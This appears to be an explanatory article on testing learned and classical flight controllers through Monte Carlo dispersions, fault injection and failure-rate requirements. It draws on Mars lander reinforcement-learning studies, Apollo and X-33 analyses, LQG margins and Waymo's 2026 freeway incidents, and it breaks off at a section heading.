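# Testing learned controllers under dispersed conditions and injected failures

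## Controllers, dispersed conditions and injected faults

A controller is the part of a vehicle or machine that turns measurements into commands. An autopilot, for instance, uses airspeed and attitude to move the control surfaces. Engineers traditionally derive the rule for doing this, the control law, from a model of the system. A learned controller gets its parameters from training on data or simulated experience, and is usually a neural network. With either kind, the actual vehicle and weather will differ somewhat from what the designers assumed. Engineers therefore run a controller many times in simulation before trusting it, with different masses, winds and starting positions, and sometimes with a broken component. The practice is much older than learned controllers, and NASA used it for the Moon landings.

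### Feedback control on a lander

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Planetary Powered Descent and Landing* (Gaudet, Linares and Furfaro, 2018) describes a simulated Mars landing that illustrates what the two kinds of controller have to do. The rocket-powered lander has a mass of 2,000 kg and four thrusters, each producing between 1,000 and 5,000 newtons. Every 0.2 seconds, the controller receives a new estimate of the lander's motion from the navigation system and returns four thrust levels. A good landing ends within 5 metres of the target at less than 2 metres per second, with the lander nearly upright and hardly rotating.

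Take the vertical speed alone. Martian gravity pulls on the lander with about 7,420 newtons, so the same amount of thrust holds a steady rate of descent. If the lander is 100 kg heavier than planned, a thrust schedule worked out in advance falls 371 newtons short. After ten seconds the lander is descending almost 1.8 metres per second too fast, which uses up nearly the whole speed allowance at touchdown. Feedback control corrects for this by measuring the speed and adjusting the thrust:

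thrust = 7,420 + K × (target velocity − measured velocity)

Velocity is positive upwards, and the gain K sets the strength of the correction. With K at 2,000 newtons per metre per second, the heavier lander settles only 0.19 metres per second from its target velocity. This is a simple classical controller, with a model (the expected weight) and one number to tune. The common PID controller has three gains to tune, one each for the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

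A higher gain leaves a smaller error, up to a point. Because each command holds for 0.2 seconds, every update multiplies a disturbance in speed by 1 − 0.2K/m, where K is the gain and m is the mass. At a gain of 2,000, that factor is 0.8 and the disturbance dies away. Above 20,000, the factor falls below −1, so each correction overshoots by more than the original error and the swings in speed grow. Ignoring thrust limits, the gain could increase tenfold before the lander lost stability. Control engineers call this allowance the gain margin. The phase margin is the corresponding allowance for shifts in timing, and MathWorks' *Stability Analysis* treats the two together as an estimate of how safely a feedback system stays stable.

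### A policy trained by reinforcement learning

Gaudet and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of writing down a law of this kind. In this method, designers write a reward, which scores each moment of a simulated descent, and an algorithm adjusts the controller to raise the total score. The resulting map from measurements to commands is called a policy. Their reward subtracted points for straying from a target velocity that shrinks as the lander nears the ground, for using thrust and for tilting too far. It added 10 points for a landing within all the limits. It also gave a small constant bonus at every step. The other step-by-step terms were all negative, so without the bonus the policy could have improved its score by tipping the lander over to end the descent early.

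Training ran for 300,000 episodes, each a simulated descent from a random starting state. After every 120 episodes, the algorithm, proximal policy optimization, adjusted the network's weights slightly to favour actions that had turned out better than expected. *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty* (Chowdhury and Joshi, 2026) uses the same algorithm for a rocket that starts far to the side of its pad. The network in that study takes 29 numbers as input, has two layers of 128 units and selects one of 18 combinations of thrust and tilt commands. It has about 21,000 adjustable weights and was trained over 16 million decisions.

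No single one of those weights corresponds to K, and nobody can read a gain margin from them. Gaudet and colleagues concede that their approach lacks stability guarantees, but they argue that the guarantees of classical methods hold only if the model matches the real system, and that a policy can be trained and checked in a simulator too detailed for those methods. This argument has some force, but it means that confidence in a learned controller must rest mostly on testing. In return, the designers get a single policy that covers the whole range of starting states and computes a command in under a millisecond.

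Training also depends partly on chance, because the network's initial weights, the starting states and the actions the algorithm tries are random. A training seed is the number that fixes these random choices for one training run, so a different seed gives a different controller from the same method. Gaudet and colleagues note that learning does not always converge and that a designer may have to run it more than once. Chowdhury and Joshi tested one trained policy over 100,000 episodes, which provides a good deal of information about that policy, but they state that their results do not show performance across independent seeds.

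### Dispersions, faults and failed runs

Nominal conditions are the single set of parameters and starting states that the designers expect. For the Mars lander, they include a mass of 2,000 kg and gravity of 3.71 metres per second squared. A dispersion is the spread of one of these quantities around its nominal value, given as a range or a probability distribution. Gaudet and colleagues drew the mass from within 5 percent of nominal, and started the lander up to 2 km from the target in one horizontal direction and up to 1 km to either side in the other. They also applied a random force whose average in each descent lay between −100 and 100 newtons. They roughly estimated that a Martian wind of 100 metres per second would exert 162 newtons.

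A run is one simulated or real descent. A Monte Carlo campaign is a set of many runs, each with its own random draw from the dispersions. Gaudet and colleagues' campaign had 10,000 runs, with starting states drawn from the same ranges as in training, so it does not test how the policy performs outside those ranges.

Simulator parameters can be varied at random in training as well as in testing, so that the policy learns to cope with the whole range. This is called domain randomization. Gaudet and colleagues changed the mass and gravity at the start of each training episode. They also added noise to the lander's moments of inertia, which had no physical basis and served only to make the policy more robust. Chowdhury and Joshi tied most of their disturbances to a weather level between 0 and 1. They kept 15 percent of training episodes calm and raised the maximum level for the rest over the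 first half of each training stage. At full severity, thrust varied by 6 percent either way and drag by 25 percent, and commands could arrive up to a thirtieth of a second late.

A fault is a component failure, such as a thruster that goes dead or a flap that sticks, and failure injection means imposing one on purpose. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), separates the two terms, defining a fault as an unpermitted deviation in some property of the system and a failure as the permanent loss of a required function. In either usage, a thruster that runs 3 percent weak may be within its dispersion, while one that gives no thrust has a fault.

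A failed run is any run that misses the success criterion, whatever the cause. A lander with no faults that touches down 8 metres from its target has produced a failed run, but one that loses a thruster and still lands within the limits has not. Some faults limit what any controller can do. If one of the Mars lander's thrusters stops firing, the opposite one still produces at least 1,000 newtons, and the other two cannot counter the resulting torque. The controller therefore cannot keep the lander level unless it can shut off the opposite thruster.

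Testers often summarize the outcomes of a campaign with percentiles. The 99th percentile of landing error is the value that 99 percent of runs do not exceed, so in a campaign of 10,000 runs about 100 landings are worse, and these form the tail of the distribution. A percentile depends on which runs are included. Among Chowdhury and Joshi's successful landings, the median miss distance was 6.6 simulator units and the 95th percentile was 13.1, on a pad with a radius of 16. These figures leave out 3,344 failed runs, nearly all of which missed the pad, so the 95th percentile for all runs would be higher.

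### From Apollo to the X-33

Two weeks before Apollo 12 left for the Moon, Carman and Montez (1969), in *Apollo 12 (Mission H-1) Spacecraft Dispersion Analysis*, reported on 100 simulated descents of the lunar module. Each descent had its own random errors in the gyroscopes, accelerometers and landing radar, in engine thrust and propellant load, in the craft's estimate of its own position and velocity, and in the slope of the ground. A descent would have counted as an abort if it

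- ran out of propellant;
- got no radar altitude reading before the final approach;
- touched the ground before the vertical descent phase; or
- came down too fast, too low, for the ascent engine to rescue the crew.

None of the 100 did any of these. The main result was a set of ellipses around the landing site:

| Share of landings expected inside | Half-length along the track | Half-width across it |
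|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.2 nautical miles (2.2 km) | 0.4 (0.7 km) |
| 90 percent | 2.3 (4.3 km) | 0.8 (1.5 km) |
| 99 percent | 3.2 (5.9 km) | 1.1 (2.0 km) |

Only about one of 100 landings should fall outside the 99 percent ellipse, so the runs provide little data for checking it. The analysis was still useful because it traced much of the spread to accelerometer error. Cutting the assumed error to a third shrank the ellipse to 1.2 by 0.7 nautical miles.

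Carman and Montez studied dispersions but left out at least one known fault, a malfunctioning shutoff valve. The guidance system needed a period of adjustable thrust before the final approach, and 30 seconds was enough. The simulated descents implied at least 105 seconds, and the valve fault would have removed 60. Subtraction still leaves at least 45 seconds, but the runs did not combine the valve fault with the other errors, as a failure injection test would.

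Three decades later, Williams (2001), in *A Monte Carlo Dispersion Analysis of the X-33 Simulation Software*, ran a campaign ten times as large, with 1,000 simulated flights of the X-33, NASA's unmanned prototype for a reusable launch vehicle. To set the error in each uncertain quantity, the software drew a number from a normal distribution and multiplied it by that quantity's standard deviation. A flight counted as a "hit" if the vehicle stayed under control, came down at less than 6 feet per second and touched the runway at between 160 and 190 knots. In 46 flights, or 4.6 percent, the landing speed fell outside the limits even though no fault had been injected. The simulation was preliminary and had no wind in it, so the 4.6 percent is not an estimate of the failure rate in real flights.

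Nearly every landing was 20 to 30 feet left of the centre line, because the guidance software and the simulated world placed the runway in slightly different positions. Run 492 met the landing criteria and counted as a success, even though the loads about 450 seconds into the flight were far beyond the design limit and would most likely have destroyed the vehicle. The run also had an extreme shift in the centre of gravity, an uncertainty that the simulation counted twice. Williams notes that engineers had spotted the double counting before the campaign and planned to correct it in a later version.

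### The probability of instability

Apollo and the X-33 each had one controller to check. Around 1990, Robert Stengel and Laura Ryan (later Ray) at Princeton used the same kind of sampling to compare control laws, and called their measure stochastic robustness. For example, with a gain of 19,500, the simple lander law barely keeps the nominal lander stable, and any lander lighter than 1,950 kg is unstable. If the mass is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1,900 and 2,100 kg, the probability of instability is 0.25.

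Real systems have too many uncertain parameters for such a direct calculation, so Stengel and Ryan, in *Stochastic Robustness of Linear Control Systems*, draw the parameters at random many times. For each draw they compute the system's eigenvalues, which determine whether disturbances grow or die away. The fraction of draws in which at least one eigenvalue has a positive real part estimates the probability of instability. Stengel and Ryan credit the idea to earlier work on the Space Shuttle's flight control system.

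The estimated probability of instability depends on the dispersions assumed. Stengel and Ryan compared a low-gain and a high-gain design for the same unstable system, scaling the uncertainty to each design's own theoretical stability range. The probability of instability was 0.48 for the low-gain design and 0.33 for the high-gain design, but the high-gain design's range was much narrower, so it was tested against less uncertainty. Given the same spread as the low-gain design, it was unstable in 96 percent of cases.

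A stable controller can still perform poorly. Ryan and Stengel tested a controller for a flexible robot arm in *Stochastic Stability and Performance Robustness of Linear Multivariable Systems* and found no unstable case in 50,000 draws. But when they simulated 500 movements, 18.4 percent violated set bounds on speed, overshoot or final error. *Application of stochastic robustness to aircraft control systems* (Ray and Stengel, 1991) used the approach to compare three controllers for a forward-swept-wing aircraft, and *A monte carlo approach to the analysis of control system robustness* (Ray and Stengel, 1993) described it for stability and performance together. Ray's *Stochastic Robustness* added a rule for choosing between two control laws: one is statistically better once the confidence intervals around their estimated probabilities no longer overlap. Counting how often a controller breaks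 a stated limit works for any controller, including a neural network, whereas the eigenvalue test works only for linear systems.

Evaluations of learned controllers today follow much the same order. The tester first defines a failed run and sets the success rate the controller must reach, then chooses which conditions to vary, how widely to vary them, and which faults to inject. The tester can work out how many runs the campaign needs only after making these choices. If the failures that matter are too rare to turn up in random draws, the tester next runs a directed search for them. The tester then puts a classical controller through the same conditions and faults, and reports the success rates and percentiles for both controllers along with the dispersions that produced them.

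## Why good average and nominal results can mislead

A controller that does well on average, or under the conditions its designers expected, can still fail badly in a small share of runs. If each failure destroys an expensive vehicle or endangers people, those few runs can matter more than all the others.

### Mars landings with a weakened engine

Gaudet, Linares and Furfaro (2019), in *Adaptive Guidance and Integrated Navigation with Reinforcement Meta-Learning*, returned to the simulated Mars landing with a simpler lander that moves but does not rotate. They raised its maximum thrust to 24,000 newtons and weakened the engines from the start in about half of the descents. The fault divided the available vertical thrust by 1.5 and the thrust in one horizontal direction by 2.5. They made faults far more frequent than in a real engine so that training would include many examples of each kind.

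The policies received no signal that an engine had failed and could detect it only from how the lander responded to their commands. Three of the four learned policies were therefore recurrent, meaning that part of the network's output at each step becomes an input at the next and acts as a short memory. The training algorithm traced the effects of this memory back 1, 20 or 60 steps (0.2, 4 or 12 seconds of flight), depending on the policy. The fourth policy had no memory. For a classical comparison, Gaudet and colleagues used DR/DV, a guidance law that computes the thrust from a formula. They gave it the lander's true starting mass, which the policies did not get.

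Each controller flew 10,000 test descents. A good landing meant touching down within 5 metres of the target at less than 2 metres per second. DR/DV hit the ground at 19.5 metres per second on average, which was enough to rule it out. Among the learned policies, the one-step version had the lowest average touchdown speed, at 0.96 metres per second, just ahead of the 20-step version at 0.98. But the one-step policy's worst landing was at 42.88 metres per second, compared with 1.15 for the 20-step policy.

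The landing positions show how little a disaster can move an average. The one-step policy missed the target by 0.9 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 6.4 metres and a maximum of 511.2 metres. Spread over 10,000 runs, the 511-metre miss adds only 0.05 metres to the mean. Its effect on the variance, the square of the standard deviation, is much larger:

variance due to the worst run = (511.2 − 0.9)² / 10,000 ≈ 26 square metres

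total variance = 6.4² ≈ 41 square metres

One run in 10,000 therefore accounts for about 64 percent of the variance. At least one more run must have missed the 5-metre limit, because the other landings account for the remaining 15 square metres. If they had all been within 5 metres of the target, their variance could not have exceeded about 3.5 square metres, given their average.

Distance cannot be negative, so a standard deviation seven times the mean should prompt any reader to check the tail of the distribution. Extreme values are harder to suspect from the speed figures. With a mean of 0.96 metres per second and a standard deviation of 0.74, a reader who assumed a normal distribution would expect the fastest of 10,000 landings to be just under 4 metres per second, less than a tenth of the actual figure.

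The ranking of the policies may not generalize. Gaudet and colleagues report one trained policy of each kind, and the one-step version might have done better or worse with another training seed. They first tried a milder fault, which halved the horizontal thrust, but all the learned policies performed about equally well under it. They then made the fault harsher to show differences between the policies, and do not state whether they retrained the policies for it.

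### Low averages and bad landings

Two other tests in the same study, again with 10,000 descents each, produced an even sharper conflict between the average and the worst case. In one, the engines needed six times as much propellant for the same thrust, so the 2,000 kg lander lost about 1,200 kg on the way down. In the other, the position and velocity readings were wrong by up to 10 percent. The table gives touchdown speeds in metres per second:

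| Controller | Engine fault: mean | Worst | High fuel use: mean | Worst | Biased readings: mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR/DV (classical) | 19.51 | 63.13 | 0.63 | 5.39 | 0.48 | 20.14 |
| Policy without memory | 1.00 | 4.76 | 0.92 | 5.25 | 1.11 | 1.48 |
| One-step policy | 0.96 | 42.88 | 0.98 | 6.48 | 1.11 | 22.39 |
| 20-step policy | 0.98 | 1.15 | 1.17 | 1.36 | 1.40 | 22.26 |
| 60-step policy | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.06 | 1.21 | 1.31 | 1.69 |

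With high fuel use, the three controllers with the lowest average landing speeds all exceeded the limit of 2 metres per second at least once, while the 20-step and 60-step policies, which had the highest averages, never did. With biased readings, the classical law's average landing speed was less than half that of any learned policy, but its worst landing was at 20 metres per second.

Good results under one set of dispersions are weak evidence of good results under another. The 20-step policy had the best worst-case speed in the engine test, but with biased readings it hit the ground at 22 metres per second in one run and missed the target by up to 184 metres. Gaudet and colleagues suggest that the policy may have treated the error in its readings as a force on the lander and compensated for it. If so, the memory that helped it cope with a weak engine made its landings worse when the readings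 were biased. Only the 60-step policy kept its speed below 2 metres per second in all three tests, but its worst miss with biased readings, 5.5 metres, was just outside the limit.

### An optimal classical controller with almost no margin

The classical law's bad landings in these tests fit an older finding in control theory that a controller can be optimal for its model and still fail when the real system differs very slightly from that model.

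The standard example is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator. The designer supplies a linear model of the system, the strength of the random disturbances and measurement noise, and weights that set how much errors matter compared with control effort. The LQG regulator is the controller that minimizes the average weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort for that model. It uses a Kalman filter to estimate the system's state from the noisy measurements, then multiplies this estimate by a set of gains to produce the command.

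When the controller can measure every state directly and needs no filter, this kind of design has guaranteed stability margins. For instance, the gain can double without making the system unstable. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that no such margin is guaranteed once the filter is in the loop.

Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one command and one measurement. Let q be the weight on errors relative to control effort, and let σ be the strength of the disturbances relative to the measurement noise. Let m be the true strength of the actuator divided by its modelled strength, so that m is 1 under nominal conditions. The system can be stable only if

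1 + (1 − m) × d × f > 0, where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

The actuator can therefore be stronger than modelled by a fraction of at most 1/(d × f). This limit is 5.6 percent when q and σ are both 1, 0.67 percent when both are 100, and 0.01 percent when both are 10,000. A similar condition limits how much weaker the actuator can be. By comparison, the simple lander law with a gain of 2,000 could tolerate a tenfold increase in actuator strength.

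At m = 1, all these designs are stable and have the lowest possible average cost, so a simulation under nominal conditions would show no problem. Raising q penalizes errors more heavily, which leads to larger gains. The filter predicts the effect of each command as if the actuator were exactly as strong as modelled. The cost has no term for tolerance to an actuator that differs from the model, so the optimization will reduce that tolerance by any amount if doing so lowers the cost even slightly.

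Optimization does not always do this, since the version without a filter has guaranteed margins. Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each LQG design individually. He also suggested designing the filter for fictitious extra noise, which makes it less than optimal for the expected noise but may restore some margin. The weakness is therefore not unique to learned controllers.

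### What training adds to the problem

Reinforcement learning also optimizes an average. Gaudet and Linares (2019), in *Adaptive Guidance with Reinforcement Meta-Learning*, write the quantity that the training algorithm tries to maximize as

J(θ) = E[r(τ)]

θ is the network's weights, τ is one simulated descent, and r(τ) is the total reward in that descent, with later rewards counting somewhat less. E is the average over all the descents that training can generate. With domain randomization, this average covers many masses, winds and faults, which is an advantage over an LQG design for a single model, but it is still an average of reward.

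In the 2019 landing study, a policy earned a 10-point bonus for a good landing and lost all of it whether it missed by 6 metres or 500. If only this bonus is counted, one failure in 10,000 descents lowers the average reward by 0.001 points. The reward also subtracted 0.01 points at each step for every metre per second of deviation from the target velocity. The policy could therefore offset the lost bonus by tracking that velocity 0.1 metres per second more closely during one 0.2-second step of each descent. A descent that strays far from the target velocity also incurs extra tracking penalties, but no part of the reward reflects the price of a lander.

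Rare failures also give the algorithm little to learn from. In one of the study's experiments, each update of the network used 30 episodes. A failure that occurs in 1 of 10,000 episodes would appear in about one update in 333, and the other updates would contain no direct information about it. Injecting an engine fault into half the episodes solves this problem for engine faults, but not for a rare combination of speed, position and disturbance that nobody thought to make more common.

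A policy is not guaranteed to behave sensibly outside its training conditions. Gaudet and Linares note that policies without memory can do well when trained with uncertain parameters, provided the uncertainty is "not too extreme". Designers can make sensible behavior more likely. For example, the landing policy receives its velocity error, altitude and time to go, but not its horizontal position, so its inputs during a descent from farther away may be much like those in training. This is a good reason to expect the policy to handle such a descent, but designers still need to test it.

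### The cost of a rare failure

Suppose that a mission is worth 500 million dollars and that a failed landing loses all of it. Controller A fails in 1 of 200 flights and controller B in 1 of 5,000. The expected loss per flight is the probability of failure multiplied by the cost:

A: 500 million / 200 = 2.5 million dollars

B: 500 million / 5,000 = 0.1 million dollars

Controller A must therefore save or earn 2.4 million dollars more per flight than B, through lower fuel use or a larger payload, to break even. Either controller would very probably pass a few nominal runs.

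Now suppose that the engineers compare average landing errors instead. In successful flights A lands 0.5 metres from the target and B lands 1 metre away, and in failed flights both miss by 50 metres:

A: 0.995 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 50 = 0.75 metres

B: 0.9998 × 1 + 0.0002 × 50 = 1.01 metres

A is the better controller by this measure, although its expected loss is 25 times as high. The half metre that A gains in ordinary landings has no value if both landings are well within the limits, but the average counts it in every flight. The average also counts a lost mission as 50 metres of error.

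An average of the actual harm from each run already accounts for the tail, because each failure counts in full. An average of reward or tracking error does so only if the reward or error changes in proportion to the harm. Many control designs, including LQG, square the error, which gives large errors more weight, but the square of a miss distance doesn't measure harm either.

The expected loss depends on what a failure costs and how often it happens, and both can be hard to establish. The price of the lander may be only part of the cost. If a crash would also end a programme worth 2 billion dollars, A has to earn 9.6 million dollars more per flight. An agency with only one lander cannot make up a loss over later flights, so it may reasonably pay more than the break-even amount for the safer controller.

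### Waymo's crash record and the freeway ban

In November 2026, a good average and a handful of alarming events led to a public dispute over Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The software that drives a car does much more than a lander's controller, but judging it raises a similar question. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figure of 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June. Waymo puts the rates at 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for the human benchmark, a difference of 841 crashes over the whole distance. An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind that people typically report to the police.

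On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic the next day. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets but continued its service on city streets.

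The average and the ban are consistent because they concern different roads. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison, so it compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets. Even if the comparison had included freeways, the cars that entered the closure would not have added to the count of injury crashes, because nobody was hurt. The department was concerned about what could happen when a car enters an area where people are working.

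Waymo had also seen the problem before. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes similar incidents in the spring, after which Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 cars. The company began bringing the rides back in late July, and the incursions resumed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November and was still working on a remedy. Three cars made the same mistake at the same closure, which suggests that the software handles a particular condition badly rather than failing at random.

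The 82 percent figure also combines very different results. In Waymo's data, its cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. The company considers its mileage still too small to compare death rates. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the constant changes to Waymo's software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles.

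The average is still strong evidence that Waymo's cars have reduced injuries on the streets where they drive. To show that the cars are safe enough, Waymo relies on a safety case rather than this average. A safety case is a structured argument with evidence, which Waymo prepares before releasing a new version.

### How much the worst cases should count

One objection to judging controllers by their worst results is that the worst case has no natural limit. A tester can always imagine a stronger wind or a second broken engine. Even under fixed conditions, the maximum error tends to grow with the number of runs and depends partly on luck. A policy that fails in 1 of 10,000 descents has a 37 percent chance of completing 10,000 runs without failing. The 20-step policy could therefore have a failure rate of that size even though it had no failures in the engine test.

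Gaudet and colleagues tested policies that had to land using only radar readings. Every policy had at least one touchdown above 50 metres per second, even with the radar pointed at the target. Because there were so many large outliers, they suggest comparing the network designs by their averages. This is reasonable for deciding which design to develop further, since one extreme run is weak evidence about the design in general. But none of those policies was fit to fly, and averages between 1.6 and 2.3 metres per second made the better ones look almost as if they were.

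The maximum is a poor basis for a requirement. Testers can instead fix the range of conditions and the acceptable failure rate before the campaign, then count failures. They can also use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome within a stated worst share of runs, which depends less on any single run. If no controller could save the vehicle, as when a lander loses an essential thruster, the remedy is to change the hardware.

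Designing for rare conditions can reduce performance in ordinary ones, though sometimes only slightly. In the engine test, the 20-step policy landed only 0.02 metres per second faster on average than the one-step policy, and its fuel use was about the same as without a fault. With high fuel use, its average touchdown was 0.54 metres per second faster than the classical law's, but still well below the limit. A larger sacrifice is worthwhile on average only if it is smaller than the expected failure losses it prevents. If controller B needed extra fuel that displaced 3 million dollars' worth of payload per flight, A would be the better choice on average, despite failing 25 times as often.

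Delaying deployment can also cause harm. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, which modelled deploying automated cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers and waiting years for much safer ones. In the model, deploying earlier prevented more harm. This supports weighing the harm from deployment against the harm from delay, and the argument works best where the average covers the conditions in question. It gives less support for sending cars back onto freeways before they can recognize a closed lane.

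When failures are cheap, a tester may need only the average. Suppose A and B control a warehouse robot, and each failure breaks a parcel worth 20 dollars. With the same failure rates as before, the difference in expected loss is about 10 cents per parcel, which a slightly faster robot could easily make up. The company handles enough parcels for the losses to even out, so it can choose the controller with the lower average cost. The tail matters again if a dropped parcel can injure someone, or if one software error can stop every robot in the building at once.

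## Defining a failed run and setting the required success rate

Before they test a controller, engineers have to agree on what counts as a failure and how many failures they will accept. "The lander shall land safely" doesn't settle either question. Hanson and Beard, in *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification*, describe the form that NASA usually uses: the analysis must show that the vehicle meets a stated limit in at least a stated share of cases, with 10 percent consumer risk. For the Mars lander, such a requirement might have these parts:

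- Success criterion: the lander touches down within 5 metres of the target, at no more than 2 metres per second, tilted by no more than 10 degrees and rotating no faster than 5 degrees per second.
- Required share: at least 99.865 percent of descents drawn from the specified dispersions.
- Consumer risk: no more than 10 percent.

The tilt and rotation limits are only examples. In a real project they would depend on how far the lander can lean on its legs before it falls over.

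Consumer risk is the chance that the test accepts a controller that does not meet the requirement. If the requirement set no limit on this risk, a tester could run 100 descents, see no failures and declare success. A controller that fails in 1 percent of descents, over seven times the permitted rate, would pass that test 37 percent of the time. Once the required success rate and the consumer risk are fixed, the tester can calculate how many runs the campaign needs.

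The producer risk is the chance of the opposite error, rejecting a controller that meets the requirement. Hanson and Beard note that engineers typically over-design a system to keep the consumer risk low. The 10 percent accounts only for chance in the random draws, and they also warn that the statistics mean little if the simulation models the vehicle or its uncertainties wrongly.

### Combining several limits

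A descent succeeds only if it meets all four limits:

success = (miss ≤ 5 m) and (speed ≤ 2 m/s) and (tilt ≤ 10°) and (rotation ≤ 5°/s)

The criterion also has to cover runs that never reach the ground, such as one where the lander is still hovering when the simulation stops. It may also need limits on the flight before touchdown. The X-33 run that counted as a success despite destructive loads in mid-flight would have failed under a load limit. The tester should apply these limits to the simulator's true values instead of the controller's sensor readings, because a biased position reading could turn a miss into a recorded success.

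The success rate cannot be calculated from the separate pass rates for the four limits alone, because it also depends on how often a single run breaks more than one limit. Suppose the lander meets each limit in 99 percent of runs. If the same 1 percent of runs break all four limits, the success rate is 99 percent. If no run breaks more than one limit, it is 96 percent. Multiplying the four pass rates gives 96.06 percent, which is correct only if the violations are independent.

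The required success rate must therefore apply to all the limits together. Requiring 99.865 percent for each of four limits separately would allow an overall success rate as low as 99.46 percent. If the tester has only the separate rates, the safe method is to divide the permitted failures among the limits, so that at most 0.034 percent of runs may violate each one. This guarantees the overall rate, but it may reject a good controller whose violations occur in the same runs.

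### What the rocket landing study counted as a success

Chowdhury and Joshi give unusually full data on how violations overlap. Their simulated rocket starts 1,000 to 1,500 units to the side of its pad and 900 to 1,300 units up. They trained the policy with a curriculum, a sequence of tasks leading up to the full problem. It first learned to fly to a hover point 300 units above the pad, then to descend softly from almost directly overhead, and finally to do both in one flight. The last stage took half of the training, and a fifth of its episodes repeated the earlier tasks so that the policy would retain those skills.

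A landing succeeded if the rocket came down within 16 units of the pad's centre, with a downward speed of at most 0.2 units per frame and a horizontal speed of at most 0.25. The simulator runs 60 frames per second. Of 100,000 test flights, 96,656 succeeded, or 96.7 percent. Another 107 ran out of time, and 3,237 touched down but broke at least one limit:

| Limits broken | Touchdowns |
|---|---|
| Position only | 2,677 |
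| Position and both speeds | 366 |
| Position and horizontal speed | 69 |
| Position and vertical speed | 67 |
| Vertical speed only | 41 |
| Both speeds | 17 |

In total, 3,179 touchdowns broke the position limit, 491 broke the vertical speed limit and 452 broke the horizontal speed limit, with some breaking more than one. Multiplying the three pass rates would give an estimate of about 4,090 failed touchdowns, 26 percent more than there were, because many of the fast landings also missed the pad. In other systems, multiplying could underestimate the failures. For instance, a rocket has to lean to move sideways, so the flights that reach the pad from farthest away might also land most tilted.

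The success rule has no tilt limit. In the final stage, Chowdhury and Joshi removed the penalties for tilt at each step so that the rocket could lean to accelerate and brake. A successful landing still earned 40 points, plus up to 10 for a soft touchdown and a tilt term of 5 × (1 − tilt/10°). The most tilted successful landing was at 50.7 degrees, which makes the tilt term −20.4. The policy therefore still earned at least 19.6 points for that landing, whereas any failed touchdown would have brought a penalty of at least 15.

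Chowdhury and Joshi say their 96.7 percent success rate is not an upright-landing rate, because their success rule has no limit on tilt. They suggest adding a limit of 10 degrees but give no success rate for the stricter rule. Finding the exact rate requires a count of the flights that meet all four limits, but their published figures are enough to calculate a maximum. Among the successful landings, the 95th percentile of tilt was 10.15 degrees, so at least 5 percent of them, or about 4,830, tilted by more than 10 degrees. The stricter success rate is therefore at most 91.8 percent, and the failure rate is at least 8.2 percent instead of 3.3. More than half of the failures under the stricter rule were counted as successes under the original one.

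The success rate also depends on the weather in the test. The policy succeeded in 98.8 percent of calm flights, but only 88.1 percent when the weather level was above 0.8. It would meet a 95 percent requirement across all test flights but miss it in severe weather, so the requirement has to state which conditions it applies to.

### Three-sigma levels

The figure of 99.865 percent comes from the normal distribution, in which 99.73 percent of values lie within three standard deviations (3σ) of the mean and 0.135 percent lie beyond each end of that range. The two-sided level, 99.73 percent, suits a quantity that can be wrong in either direction, such as a landing's distance to the left or right of a runway's centre line. A touchdown speed has only an upper limit, so the one-sided level of 99.865 percent applies.

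Engineers use "three sigma" for both the two-sided level of 99.73 percent, which allows one failure in 370 runs, and the one-sided level of 99.865 percent, which allows one in 741. In one example, Hanson and Beard use 99.73 percent as a one-sided level, which corresponds to 2.78 sigma. A requirement should therefore state the percentage instead of a sigma level.

The label is more misleading when the outcomes are not Gaussian. Miss distance is a good example, because it isn't normally distributed even if the errors behind it are. Suppose the lander's north–south and east–west errors are independent and normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.67 metres each. Three sigma is then 5 metres in each direction, which seems to match the limit. But the lander can also miss diagonally, and the chance of landing more than three sigma from the target is

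e^(−3²/2) = e^(−4.5) = 1.1 percent

If a lander's errors in two horizontal directions are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.67 metres, its three-sigma error in each direction is 5 metres. It will land more than 5 metres from the target in about 1.1 percent of descents, eight times the 0.135 percent that the "three-sigma" label suggests. To land within 5 metres in 99.865 percent of descents, it would need a standard deviation of 1.38 metres in each direction. If the shape of a distribution is unknown, as much as 10 percent of it can lie more than three standard deviations above the mean.

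Hanson and Beard avoid the problem by treating 99.865 percent as a share of runs and counting failures, which works for any distribution. The main alternative is to assume a distribution and use the measured values. Johnson and White (2012) tested such methods for NASA in *Probabilistic Requirements (Partial) Verification Methods Best Practices Improvement Variables Acceptance Sampling Calculators*. They found that the methods usually need fewer runs for the same protection, but that some need far more when the distribution is strongly skewed. They still prefer pass/fail counting, and consider the alternative only when counting would take too many runs. The case for counting is even stronger for learned controllers like the one-step policy in the engine test, whose worst landing was hard to predict from its ordinary ones.

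The required success rate should be based on the cost of failure. At the conventional three-sigma level of 99.865 percent, the 500-million-dollar mission in the earlier example has an expected loss of up to 675,000 dollars per flight. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much it would cost to reduce it, which the three-sigma level doesn't take into account.

### The scale used in civil aviation

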